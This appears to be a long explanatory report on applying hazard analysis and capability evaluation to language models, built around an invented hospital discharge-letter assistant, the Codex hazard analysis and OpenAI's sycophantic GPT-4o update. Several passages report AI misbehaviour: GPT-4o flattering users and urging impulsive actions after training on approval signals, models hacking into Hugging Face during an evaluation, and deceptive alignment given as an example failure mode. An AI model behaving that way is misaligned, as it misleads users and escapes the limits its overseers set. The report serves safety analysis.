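# Capability Evaluation and Risk Assessment for Generative AI When Failure Modes Are Unknown

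## What do hazard analysis, risk assessment and capability evaluation each do?

Hazard analysis is a structured search for the conditions in which a system can hurt people, and for their causes. Engineers developed it for reactors, aircraft, chemical plants and medical devices. Once they have found a hazard, they use risk assessment to judge how likely and how severe the harm from it is, and whether that is acceptable. Capability evaluation, which comes from a different field, tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Developers, governments and outside researchers now run such tests on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

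Classical hazard analysis starts from knowledge of what a system does and how it fails. People have only part of that knowledge for a large language model. Can engineers first test what the model can do, then use the results to judge risk soundly? How much can they learn from testing about failures that nobody has seen yet?

### From a wrong dose to an injured patient

Suppose a hospital installs an assistant built on a language model. When a patient is ready to go home, the assistant reads the patient's record and drafts the discharge letter, which tells the family doctor what happened on the ward and which medicines the patient should now take. It drafts 500 letters a day. A hospital doctor checks each draft, corrects it where necessary and signs it.

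A patient takes 10 mg of methotrexate, an arthritis drug, once a week. The assistant's draft gives the dose as 10 mg once a day, which can kill. This is a failure under the definition that *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) takes from an international software standard: the end of a system's ability to perform a required function, or its inability to perform within specified limits. The failure mode is the particular way the system fails, which here is giving a dose that differs from the record.

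If the doctor spots the error, nothing more happens. If the doctor misses it and signs, the hospital sends out a letter prescribing daily doses of a drug meant to be taken weekly. This is a hazard, meaning a condition or system state that can lead to harm. A pharmacist may still query the prescription. The loss, an outcome that the people affected regard as unacceptable, occurs only if the patient takes the tablets and falls ill.

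A hazard can also arise when the assistant has not failed. Suppose a nurse typed the wrong dose into the record a week earlier. If the assistant copies it accurately, it meets its specification, but the same dangerous letter goes out. Khlaaf treats this possibility as central to what engineers mean by safety. A system that does what its makers intended can still harm people, so testing whether it meets their intentions cannot replace a search for hazards.

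Definitions of a hazard differ. In *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) define a hazard as a potential source of an adverse outcome, like bleach or a swimming pool, and count the behaviours of a language model as hazards. By their definition, the wrong draft would be a hazard even before a doctor looked at it. The difference matters in practice because it determines whether the doctor's check counts as preventing the hazard or as stopping the hazard from becoming a loss.

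Risk combines the likelihood that a hazard arises and leads to harm with the severity of that harm. A misspelled street name may appear in many letters without hurting anyone, while a daily dose of methotrexate may appear only once a year and kill a patient. If a list of failure modes leaves out likelihood and severity, the hospital can't use it to decide which of these errors a pharmacist should spend time on.

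### Finding hazards, then weighing them

In *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), the FDA, the US medical-device regulator, describes what a manufacturer should do before selling an infusion pump, a bedside device that delivers fluid or medicine to a patient at a set rate. The hazard analysis should identify hazards and their potential causes. For uncontrolled flow of the drug, the FDA's examples of causes are a broken valve, a pump placed much higher than the infusion site, and tubing damage that lets the drug flow by gravity. The manufacturer should also look for hazards from electrical, software, mechanical, biological and other sources, including a user pressing the wrong key, and should consult complaints, published literature and recall databases for similar pumps.

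In risk assessment, the team then estimates each hazard's likelihood and severity, often on a risk matrix (a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other), and decides which hazards it must reduce. The search for hazards has to come first, because a team cannot assess a hazard it has missed. Some authors use "risk assessment" for the whole sequence, including the search. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term even more broadly, as a heading for tests of AI systems, system safety assessment and the study of effects on society.

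Engineers have several techniques for the search, and four of them recur in the literature on AI.

**Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)** goes through a device part by part, or a procedure step by step. At each point the team asks how this could fail, what would follow and what might cause it. The team then scores severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, commonly from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. *Risks in the Implementation and Use of Smart Pumps* (Manrique-Rodríguez, Sánchez-Galindo and colleagues, 2014) describes an FMEA by two intensive-care paediatricians, two clinical pharmacists and a nurse manager. They ran the analysis before their ward adopted new pumps and again eighteen months later. By then, their changes had made the problems less likely to occur and easier to detect.

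**A fault tree** works backwards from one unwanted event to its causes. For the hospital, the event might be "patient takes a wrong dose after discharge". The analyst draws an AND gate under it, because the draft must have a wrong dose, the hospital doctor must miss it, and the pharmacist must miss it too. The wrong dose in the draft has an OR gate under it, because either the assistant changed the dose or the record was already wrong. Given a probability for each event at the bottom, the analyst can calculate one for the event at the top.

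**An event tree** runs forwards from a first event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether that safeguard works. Suppose one draft in 1,000 has a wrong dose, doctors miss one in ten of these errors, and one missed error in 50 injures a patient (all three figures are invented). At 500 letters a day, that gives an average of one wrong draft every two days, one wrong signed letter every 20 days and one injured patient every 1,000 days. Each figure has to hold for the cases that reach its branch. Doctors who catch nine in ten of all dose errors may catch far fewer of the wrong doses that look ordinary.

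*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident.

**A hazard and operability study (HAZOP)** comes from the chemical industry. A team states what each part of a process is meant to do, then applies a fixed set of guide words to that intention: no, more, less, reverse, other than. For an infusion pump, "no flow" could mean a blocked tube, and "reverse flow" could mean a pump standing too low. The team asks what could cause each problem and what would follow. For a discharge letter, "other than" might mean the letter gives a dose from another patient's record.

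All four techniques rely on people who know the system well enough to supply the events. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a newer technique, starts from losses and unsafe control actions, so it requires less of that knowledge at the outset.

### One row of the form, filled in twice

A slide from VMIA, the state insurer of Victoria, Australia, shows a completed FMEA row for a nurse entering a dose into a hospital pump. The middle column below gives that row, and the right-hand column is an attempt to fill in the same row for the discharge-letter assistant the day before it goes into use.

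| Cell of the form | Infusion pump (VMIA) | Discharge-letter assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Process step | Entering the dose into the pump | Carrying the dose from the record into the draft |
| Failure mode | Wrong dose entered | Draft gives a dose that differs from the record |
| Effect | Nurse resets the pump, or patient gets the wrong treatment and suffers significant harm | Doctor corrects the draft, or patient takes the wrong dose and suffers significant harm |
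| Severity | 10 | 10 |
| Causes | Illegible drug chart; unclear screen; unclear which channel the nurse is programming | Guesses only: two doses in the record, an unusual abbreviation |
| Occurrence | 1 | Unknown |
| Current control | Drug-library software blocks doses outside a set range | Doctor reads and signs the letter |
| Detection | 3 | Unknown |
| Risk priority number | 30 | Anything from 10 to 1,000 |
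| Recommended action | None | No basis for choosing one |

The upper cells are easy to fill in, because anyone who knows what a discharge letter is for can name this failure mode and see that it might kill a patient. Causes are harder to identify. An engineer can look at a confusing screen and redesign it, but "two doses in the record" is only a guess about what might trigger the model's error.

The occurrence score is based on how often a failure happens. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* gave a 10 to failures that happen more than once in an eight-hour shift, a 7 to weekly ones, and a 1 to those rarer than once in six years. A ward that has used the same pumps for years can at least try to estimate these frequencies, but the hospital has no history with its assistant on which to base an estimate.

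A doctor reads every letter, which makes detection look easier to score, but that check may not justify a good score. In a second row on the VMIA slide, a nurse sets the dose for the wrong intravenous line, and the controls are manual checks by nurses and labels on the bags. That row has a detection score of 9, close to the worst possible, and a risk priority number of 90. If the hospital used the same detection score for its own human check, the assistant's risk priority number would be between 90 and 900, depending on the occurrence score, which nobody has.

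The pump's scores are less reliable than they look. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of the technique in children's hospitals, cites a study of continuous drug infusions that gave "programming the pump" a score of 269, while VMIA gave a similar step 30. Different teams scored different procedures, so both scores could be right, but such a wide gap shows how much the scores depend on each team's judgement. The VMIA slide ends with the remark that the structure was useful but "did not add value in this review".

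Still, the pump team has evidence to argue over. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 70 recalls of the most serious class from 2001 to 2017. It identified inaccurate dosing, too much fluid or too little, as an important source of risk, and component failure as the main direct cause. The hospital could gather similar evidence to fill in some of its own blanks, by counting wrong doses in a few thousand trial drafts and planting errors to see how many the doctors catch. Those counts would complete this row, but the team still wouldn't know which other rows the form should have, and an assistant that can write any sentence can go wrong in more ways than a pump with a motor, a valve and a keypad.

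### What a capability evaluation measures

The empty "causes" cell follows from how developers build these models. A large language model is a neural network, a vast set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers, that takes in text and produces more text piece by piece. Nobody writes the rules for doing this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the model makes mistakes. Further training then fits the model to particular uses. Khlaaf writes that the design of such a model "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". The hospital's engineers therefore cannot inspect the assistant to find the part that copies doses.

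In a capability evaluation, testers give the model work and mark the results. The hospital might take 1,000 old records for which pharmacists have agreed the correct list of medicines, have the model produce each list, and count how many it gets right. The result describes how well that version of the model does the task with those records and instructions. It also depends on whether the testers ran the model alone or the whole system. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The hospital's assistant is also a system, made up of a model, a link to the records and a letter template, and a fault in any of these can lead to a wrong dose.

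A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. For the comparison to be fair, everyone has to use the same tasks, so the tasks will seldom match a particular hospital's records. The US standards institute NIST has worked on both fair comparison and local fit in 2026. NIST wrote, when announcing *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". In August it followed with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for tailoring assessments to a particular use.

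A capability is what a model can do, and a tendency is what it usually does. The two are easily confused. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a news summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, quotes a line about "capability evaluations to assess potentially dangerous behaviours", but a behaviour is something a model does, and a model may have an ability it does not use. Suppose the assistant finds the correct dose in 99 out of 100 records when a tester asks only for the dose. It may do worse when asked for a whole letter, because the dose is then one of forty details. A poor score does not prove that the assistant lacks the ability, since a better-worded request might have produced the correct dose.

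How much the distinction matters depends on the worry. Someone worried that a model will help a criminal needs to know the most it can do, because the criminal will keep trying until the model succeeds. The hospital cares more about what the assistant does in routine use, such as on the 300th letter.

Harm is even further removed from what a capability evaluation measures, because it depends on people and circumstances outside the model. Derczynski and colleagues give the example of false information, which may carry a high risk when someone asks a model about politics and a low risk when someone is writing fiction. If the hospital stopped requiring the doctor's signature and sent the drafts straight out, the risk to patients would rise, but the assistant's score on the 1,000 records would stay the same.

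*Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice* (2025) examines language models that write clinical notes, a use that companies had promoted as low-risk and high-reward. It traces the problems to mismatches between how clinicians actually document their work and how users expect a model to behave, not to poor language generation. A test of writing quality alone would have missed these problems.

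## Which assumptions of traditional hazard analysis fail for language models?

Traditional hazard analysis assumes that engineers start with five kinds of knowledge about a system. For an infusion pump, they have a specification of what it should do, and they know the conditions in which nurses will use it. They also have failure rates for its parts, can list most of the ways it might fail, and can explain its behaviour from its design. For a language model, some of this knowledge is missing and some is only harder to get.

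### The function and the conditions of use

A valve in a pump has one function, and an engineer can specify the flow rate at which it has failed. Some standards also assume that the intended function is safe, as ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) notes of the older road-vehicle standard ISO 26262. Engineers who follow ISO 26262 look for faults that make the car depart from that function.

A general-purpose language model has no specification that defines the correct output for each request. People ask ChatGPT for poems, tax advice and computer code, and nobody has written down what a correct answer to each would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most risk-management standards for AI predate such models and address systems with one narrow task. An organisation is supposed to begin by stating the intended use. But a general-purpose model's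 capabilities vary with the wording of the request, the context and the tools it can use, and most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse it.

The hospital is in a better position because it wants only discharge letters. It can write an operational design domain, which describes the conditions, users and tasks for which the assistant should work properly. This supplies most of the missing specification, but not all. A letter should mention every important test result, but doctors will disagree about whether a slightly low sodium reading is important. Until they agree, nobody can say whether a draft that omits it has failed.

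The conditions of use are harder to specify for the assistant than for a pump. A pump's manual can give a temperature range and a maximum height above the patient, but the assistant's input is whatever staff have typed into the record, such as an abbreviation that only one ward uses, an email from a relative or the name of a drug that came onto the market last month. The hospital can control who uses the assistant, but not what the records contain. Even developers can have trouble keeping a test within its intended conditions. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, during an evaluation (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026).

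### Random and systematic failures

If a laboratory runs 1,000 identical valves until they wear out and stick, nobody can predict which one will stick next, but the group fails at a measurable rate, and a similar batch used in the same way should fail at about the same rate. Engineers call these random failures. Analysts can use the rate to set the occurrence score in an FMEA or to estimate the probabilities of the events at the bottom of a fault tree.

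Software does not wear out. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly use the same stored value at the same time. The program fails whenever that timing recurs, and moving it to a new computer of the same kind does not help. This is a systematic failure, which the ISO 26262 definition quoted by Khlaaf describes as having a specific cause that can be eliminated only by changing the design, the documentation or some other relevant factor.

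Suppose the assistant tends to read "MTX 10 mg wkly" as a daily dose of methotrexate. The error can then recur for every patient whose record has that wording. Because a language model's output usually depends partly on chance, the same record may produce a correct draft one time and a wrong one the next. The error comes from what the model learned in training, even though it appears intermittently, like a fault in a valve that sometimes sticks. It will keep coming back until somebody changes the model, its instructions or the way staff write the dose.

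The difference matters when the hospital adds a second safeguard. If two valves each stick open once in 1,000 uses, and they fail independently, both will stick open once in a million uses. Having a second copy of the model check the first gives less protection, because the copy has the same weakness. If it misses half of the first copy's errors, an error rate of one in 1,000 falls only to one in 2,000. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which AI agents running on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their separate reliabilities gave the wrong answer.

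The hospital can still count errors per 1,000 drafts. What it gets is a rate for a particular mix of records:

error rate = (share of records with the trigger × error rate on those) + (share without it × error rate on the rest)

If 2% of records contain the troublesome abbreviation, and the assistant gets half of those wrong but makes no other dose errors, its overall error rate is 1%, or five wrong drafts a day. If a rheumatology ward joins the scheme and the share of records with the abbreviation rises to 10%, the error rate rises to 5%, or 25 wrong drafts a day at the same volume, even though the assistant has not changed.

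For this reason the hospital can't simply borrow another hospital's figure. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a 2026 review of generative AI in hospital paperwork, describes a pilot study of 356 AI-drafted clinical notes. Of these, 18% had omissions, 11.5% had invented content, and 5.3% had an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected. In another study, 9 of 11 rehabilitation discharge summaries in a safety sample had at least one error that a therapist needed to check. According to the review, such small samples do not give universal error rates.

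Khlaaf concludes that FMEA and fault trees do not suit AI-based systems. She argues that engineers developed them for random failures of parts, and that measuring random failures will not uncover the design problems behind systematic ones. Her conclusion seems slightly too broad for FMEA, because hospitals also use it on procedures that people carry out, such as a nurse typing a dose into a pump, and nurses' errors are not random in the way that part failures are. Her argument is strongest against treating the occurrence score as a fixed property of the assistant.

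### Why certified software is a different case

Regulators certify ordinary software to fly aircraft even though it has no random failure rate. Why couldn't they certify a language model too?

Khlaaf describes how certification avoids the problem. If the assessed risk is too high, a team adds a safety function, such as an automatic shutdown, and sets a target for how often it may fail when needed, say once in 1,000 demands. This target is called a safety integrity level. For a mechanical part, engineers can compare the target with measured failures. For software, their confidence comes from how the program was built. They follow standards such as IEC 61508 or, in aviation, DO-178C, which require more rigorous development as the target gets stricter. Developers may have to analyse the code without running it, prove mathematically that it meets its specification, and test it comprehensively.

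This reasoning depends on the fifth assumption, that design determines behaviour. In ordinary software, a programmer can read the lines that compare a dose with a limit and see why the program blocks an overdose. This is not possible for the hospital's assistant because, as Khlaaf points out, a language model's design determines only how it learns. Even if the code for training and running the model were flawless, the model might still confuse weekly with daily doses. Khlaaf adds that many techniques that give engineers confidence in software do not transfer to machine-learning models, and that the models' scale and randomness make it hard to decide how much risk is tolerable.

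The reply about certified software is therefore only partly convincing. Software engineers can do without a random failure rate because they can examine the software's design. The hospital has neither a stable failure rate for the model nor a design that explains its behaviour.

The older methods still work for the ordinary software around the model. Khlaaf cites research in which a coding error, a value that was "not a number", caused uncontrolled acceleration. In the hospital, the link to the records and the letter template are conventional programs that engineers can inspect and test in the usual way.

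### Can a team list the failures in advance?

Jackson and colleagues say that classical probabilistic risk assessment assumes analysts can identify most failure modes beforehand. They call this "a poor fit without significant adaptation" for AI, partly because a language model can fail in a way that hides the error, such as by writing a letter that gives the wrong dose but reads as smoothly as a correct one.

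People have nevertheless written such lists. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes 15 failure modes, including calling the wrong software tool and changes in behaviour between versions. The closest case to the invented hospital is a Geneva study, *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026), which adapted an extended form of FMEA to clinical summaries. Eight experts used the literature and brainstorming to define 14 failure modes, with five-point scales for occurrence, severity and detectability. Reviewers then applied the framework to 36 discharge summaries that GPT-OSS 120B, an open model, had written from four patients' real hospital data.

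The reviewers worked independently, in two rounds, and rated the method's usability at 79.2 out of 100. By the second round, they reached moderate-to-substantial agreement on which failures were present and good agreement on severity and detectability. This agreement is useful because a hospital needs its reviewers to grade the same error the same way. It does not show that the list of 14 headings was complete, since reviewers using the same list could all overlook a type of failure that is not on it. Four patients are also a small sample of what a hospital sees.

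*Implementing Generative AI in Radiation Oncology*, by Faught, Klages and colleagues, shows how much a list of failure modes can miss. Six medical physicists each listed the ways a language model might fail as an adviser on departmental policies and guidelines. Together they found 22 failure modes. Only one, the model's limited ability to handle policy updates, appeared on all six lists. Eleven appeared on only one list, so a seventh physicist would probably have added more. A language model given the same exercise produced ten failure modes, four of which no physicist had named.

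The physicists' analysis was still worth doing. Fourteen of the 22 failure modes had a risk priority number of at least 125, the level at which guidance in their field suggests paying more attention.

Lists of failure modes for more conventional tools have gaps too. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) studied an automated tool for planning radiotherapy. Language models proposed 79 failure modes that earlier expert analyses of the tool had missed, including three high-risk ones about roles and accountability. A complete list was always an ideal, but pump makers can fill in theirs over years of complaints and recalls, provided the pump stays much the same. If the hospital's supplier replaces the language model every few months, some lessons from the old version may no longer apply.

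A team can make its list of failure modes look complete by choosing broad headings. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, a study of heart-scan reports that a language model wrote for patients, named three failure modes in advance: invented clinical implications, omitted changes over time and misread numbers. In one report, the model then wrongly inferred that the patient had received a pacemaker. The first heading covers that error, but nobody could have predicted from it that the model would go wrong about pacemakers, or which scans would trigger the error.

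### The techniques that Carlucci and colleagues rejected

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to analyse loss of control inside an AI company, where people might become unable to check, reverse or stop an AI system's changes to the company's code in time to prevent serious harm. They considered five classical techniques and chose none of them. One of the five, bow-tie analysis, draws the causes of an event on one side and its consequences on the other. The right-hand column below addresses whether their objections also apply to the hospital.

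| Technique | Why they set it aside | Does the objection hold for discharge letters? |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree, event tree, bow-tie | Traces harm to failed parts and assumes a clear triggering event | Partly. A wrong dose in a draft is a clear event, but it can arise when every part has worked as designed |
| HAZOP | Assumes process steps with a clear design intent, and no adversary | Mostly not. Each step has a clear purpose, and few people would want to sabotage a letter |
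| FMEA | Lists failures of single components and handles their interactions less well | Partly. The team can go through steps in place of components, but may still miss combinations |

Interactions between components make hazard analysis difficult even for a simple assistant. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed. In the hospital, the records link might fetch the medicine list from a patient's previous admission, with the same result. An analyst who thought of this could draw it as a fault tree, but the technique would not have helped the analyst find it.

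Carlucci and colleagues also rejected numerical risk models for loss of control. Analysts of cyberattacks can break an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and estimate each step from decades of experience. Loss of control has no established set of steps and no past catastrophes to count, and tests of what models tend to do are still immature. The hospital is in a much better position to estimate its risks because it can collect hundreds of drafts a day.

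### A strong claim and a weak one

Critics of the classical techniques seem to accept that people can apply hazard analysis to a language model with some of the inputs missing, though they can sound as if they think nobody can apply it at all. Khlaaf recommends building on MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard for the safety of whole systems, and Carlucci and colleagues turn to other forms of hazard analysis, including STPA.

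Traditional hazard analysis is workable for a language model application with a defined task. Teams in Geneva and Ohio both carried it out and learned something from it. Neither team measured whether it reduced harm to patients, so its effect on safety is still unknown.

The weak claim is well supported. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a review of research on the hospital's kind of task, found that only six studies (20%) analysed failures and only one examined the risk to patients.

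A completed form can hide such gaps. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example in which the failure mode is "deceptive alignment", meaning that a model appears to share its developers' goals while it pursues others. The severity is catastrophic and the occurrence is "low but non-zero". These ratings produce an extreme criticality score, which the example uses to justify more investment in measuring and reducing the risk. That decision may be sensible, but it follows almost entirely from the severity. No measurement supports the occurrence rating, so the score doesn't show how likely the failure is.

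Risk ratings also depend on local experience. *Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy*, a 2026 review, reports that centres new to that treatment often rated a large share of failure modes as high-risk, while experienced centres tended to rate the same ones moderate or low. Hospitals likewise have no experience with a language-model assistant when they first adopt it.

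Pan and colleagues think reliability engineers can keep most of their methods if they reinterpret the terms. Stress on a valve means heat or pressure, while stress on a language model might mean a reworded request. A repair might mean retraining the model or further restricting what it may do. Engineers can measure exposure in tasks or hours of work. Exposure is easy to forget, but ten reports of wrong doses would be much more alarming after 1,000 letters than after 100,000.

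They add that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and evidence, and that the evidence is no longer valid once the model, its source documents or its tools change. The hospital could meet these requirements for wrong doses by counting them again after each such change, but it could not meet them for failures it has never thought of.

### Scenarios that nobody has tried

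Carmakers ran into this problem with automated driving. A camera can have no fault and still fail to recognise what is in front of it. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which arise without a fault as ISO 26262 defines it, and ISO says they are particularly relevant to machine learning. The standard calls the weakness behind them a functional insufficiency, which can be a gap in the specification or a limit on performance. A triggering condition is the set of circumstances that turns this weakness into dangerous behaviour.

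The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Applied to the discharge letters, the grid might look like this:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The record gives one dose for each drug, and trial drafts copied it correctly | The record gives two doses, and in trials the assistant sometimes chose the old one |
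| **Unknown** | The record has an unusual layout that nobody has tested, and the assistant would cope with it | A nurse's note mentions the husband's medicines, and the assistant would add them to the patient's list |

Writing down the last example moves it out of the unknown unsafe cell. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains that engineers move a hazard from unknown unsafe to known unsafe by identifying it, then to known safe by mitigating it. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the standard's original feature as its explicit treatment of the unknown unsafe area.

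An unknown failure mode is one that the team has neither seen nor thought of, but that would occur under some condition the system can meet in use. "Unknown" describes the team's knowledge, so another hospital may already have met the problem. The team may also know the failure mode without knowing the trigger. Any team would list "wrong medicine in the letter", but it might not think of the note about the husband as a trigger. That scenario still counts as unknown in the grid.

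The grid does not show how much danger remains. As *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out, the size of each area represents a number of scenarios, so a large area may carry much less risk than a small one. The standard requires engineers to evaluate known scenarios explicitly and to use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. It suggests 16 methods for judging the remaining risk, but *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard gives no way to determine how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are.

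*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticizes the standard for assuming that engineers can write sufficiently complete specifications before release. This assumption is already doubtful for city traffic, and more so for a chatbot that accepts any text.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

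OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. The April update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory, fresher data and other things, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the model even more sycophantic.

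An FMEA that took the changes one at a time could easily have passed them all. OpenAI did test the combined model before release, however, and in four ways:

- Automated evaluations on fixed sets of tasks, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations concentrated on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health, but it had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy.
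- In A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small number of users, people seemed to like it.
- Expert testers, who spent time talking to the model, did not explicitly report sycophancy. Some were worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the good results, and it launched the update because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". The A/B tests were poor evidence about sycophancy because they relied on signs of approval, such as thumbs-up ratings, which a sycophantic model is good at winning. The same kind of feedback had helped train the fault into the model, so the tests were not an independent check for it.

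OpenAI watched early use for two days after the release. By Sunday 27 April it could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

On the ISO grid, this case falls between known and unknown. OpenAI knew about sycophancy as a failure mode. Its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while, its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems. But OpenAI did not know that this combination of changes would trigger it. A test for sycophancy might have helped, but a longer list of failure modes would not have, because sycophancy was already on the list.

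The conditions of use had also changed. OpenAI says people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Flattery that only irritates someone asking about a spreadsheet can harm someone deciding whether to leave a marriage.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems such as deception or unreliability, based on qualitative warnings if necessary, even when A/B tests look good. The new evaluations can catch a return of sycophancy, but to catch a behaviour that nobody has thought to test, OpenAI would still depend on someone noticing that the model seems slightly off and on managers taking that person seriously.

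## How did the Codex assessment put capability evaluation first?

OpenAI faced a version of the hospital's problem several years before the GPT-4o update. By 2021 it had built Codex, a GPT language model further trained on public code, which wrote short programs from instructions in ordinary English. OpenAI expected people to use such models through GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, or through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Nobody had years of complaints and recalls to consult about a system like this, so a team at OpenAI first tested what Codex could do, then used the results to rate its risks.

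*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex and summarised the hazard analysis. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) set out the full method. Its lead author, Heidy Khlaaf, argued a year later that FMEA and fault trees do not suit AI.

### Why test before rating the risks?

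Khlaaf and colleagues concede that this order "may seem counter-intuitive". They chose it because nobody yet fully understood such a model's abilities and failure modes, which a traditional risk assessment takes as known. Without tests, the team would have had to guess whether the model could write only a sorting routine or also the control software for a missile, and the possible harms of each are very different.

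Putting capability evaluation first is less of a reversal than it looks. Pump makers also learned what their machines could do before they assessed the risks, but they learned it so long ago that it no longer appears as a step, whereas OpenAI had to make it explicit.

Existing measures of computer-written code did not help much. One of them, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a program, because more branches give the program's author more chances to make a mistake. Another describes how running time grows with the size of the input. Both describe the finished code, and a short, fast program can still do the wrong thing. The team decided instead to grade requests by difficulty and see how difficult a request Codex could handle.

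A high-level request such as "write the software for an aircraft" is harder than "sort this list of names" because it leaves the whole design to the model. A request can also be difficult because the program has to keep track of many things at once. For this second kind of difficulty, the team borrowed attributes from formal specification, a branch of computer science in which engineers describe in mathematical notation what a program must do. The team wanted to find the limit of what Codex could do, so they assumed that the user could write a clear request. They considered inexperienced users later, in the hazard analysis.

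### What Codex could and could not do

| Attribute | What the program has to do | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Variable dependencies | Keep track of several values that affect one another | Encouraging results with two or three variables, trouble with four or more |
| Temporal reasoning | Make sure that something bad never happens (dividing by zero) or that something good eventually does (a loop ends) | Fairly good on short, narrow requests; wrong code or none on complex, unusual ones |
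| Concurrency | Coordinate processes that run at the same time and share data | Poor at every level, with no correct solution where processes had to coordinate |
| Nondeterminism | Give outputs that can differ between runs, as random-number generators and machine-learning models do | Good on small tasks; useful standard code for machine learning, which a user could correct |
| Architecture | Divide the work sensibly among several parts | Good within one function or module, poor across several |
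| Hyperproperties | Control what the outputs reveal about secret inputs | Codex could not write the building blocks |

In one example of Codex mishandling several variables, Chen and colleagues asked it for a function that takes four numbers, x, y, z and w, adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and returns the product of all four. Codex's function added 3 to y and subtracted 4 from x, but it left w unchanged and returned only z times w. For the inputs 10, 2, 3 and 6, the right answer is 6 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 180, but Codex's function returns 18. It runs without an error message, so a hurried programmer might not notice the mistake.

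They also measured how quickly Codex got worse as requests got longer. They wrote 13 simple text operations, such as "convert the string to lowercase" and "remove every third character", and chained them together. Each extra operation cut the share of correct programs by a factor of roughly two to three, so three more would cut it by a factor of roughly 8 to 27. By contrast, a human programmer who can chain two such operations can chain ten. If the same decline held for larger programs, Codex was far from being able to write a weapons system with thousands of interacting parts.

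The findings are less firm than the table suggests. Khlaaf and colleagues report that a single word in the request often determined whether Codex answered correctly, and that the surrounding code, comments and variable names also made a large difference. When Codex failed, it might have succeeded with better wording. Its training also concentrated on Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Ruby, which programmers seldom choose for concurrent systems or cryptography, and this may explain some of its weakness in those areas.

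The team also noticed that Codex occasionally wrote small helper functions, unprompted, to fetch a stored value for the main function. The skill was trivial, but they thought it might be an early sign that models would learn to build programs out of many parts.

### Losses, severities and letters

To turn these findings into ratings, the team first had to say which outcomes counted as losses. Military and industrial standards cover death, injury and damage to equipment or the environment. A language model can also do harm through what people read, so the team defined four losses:

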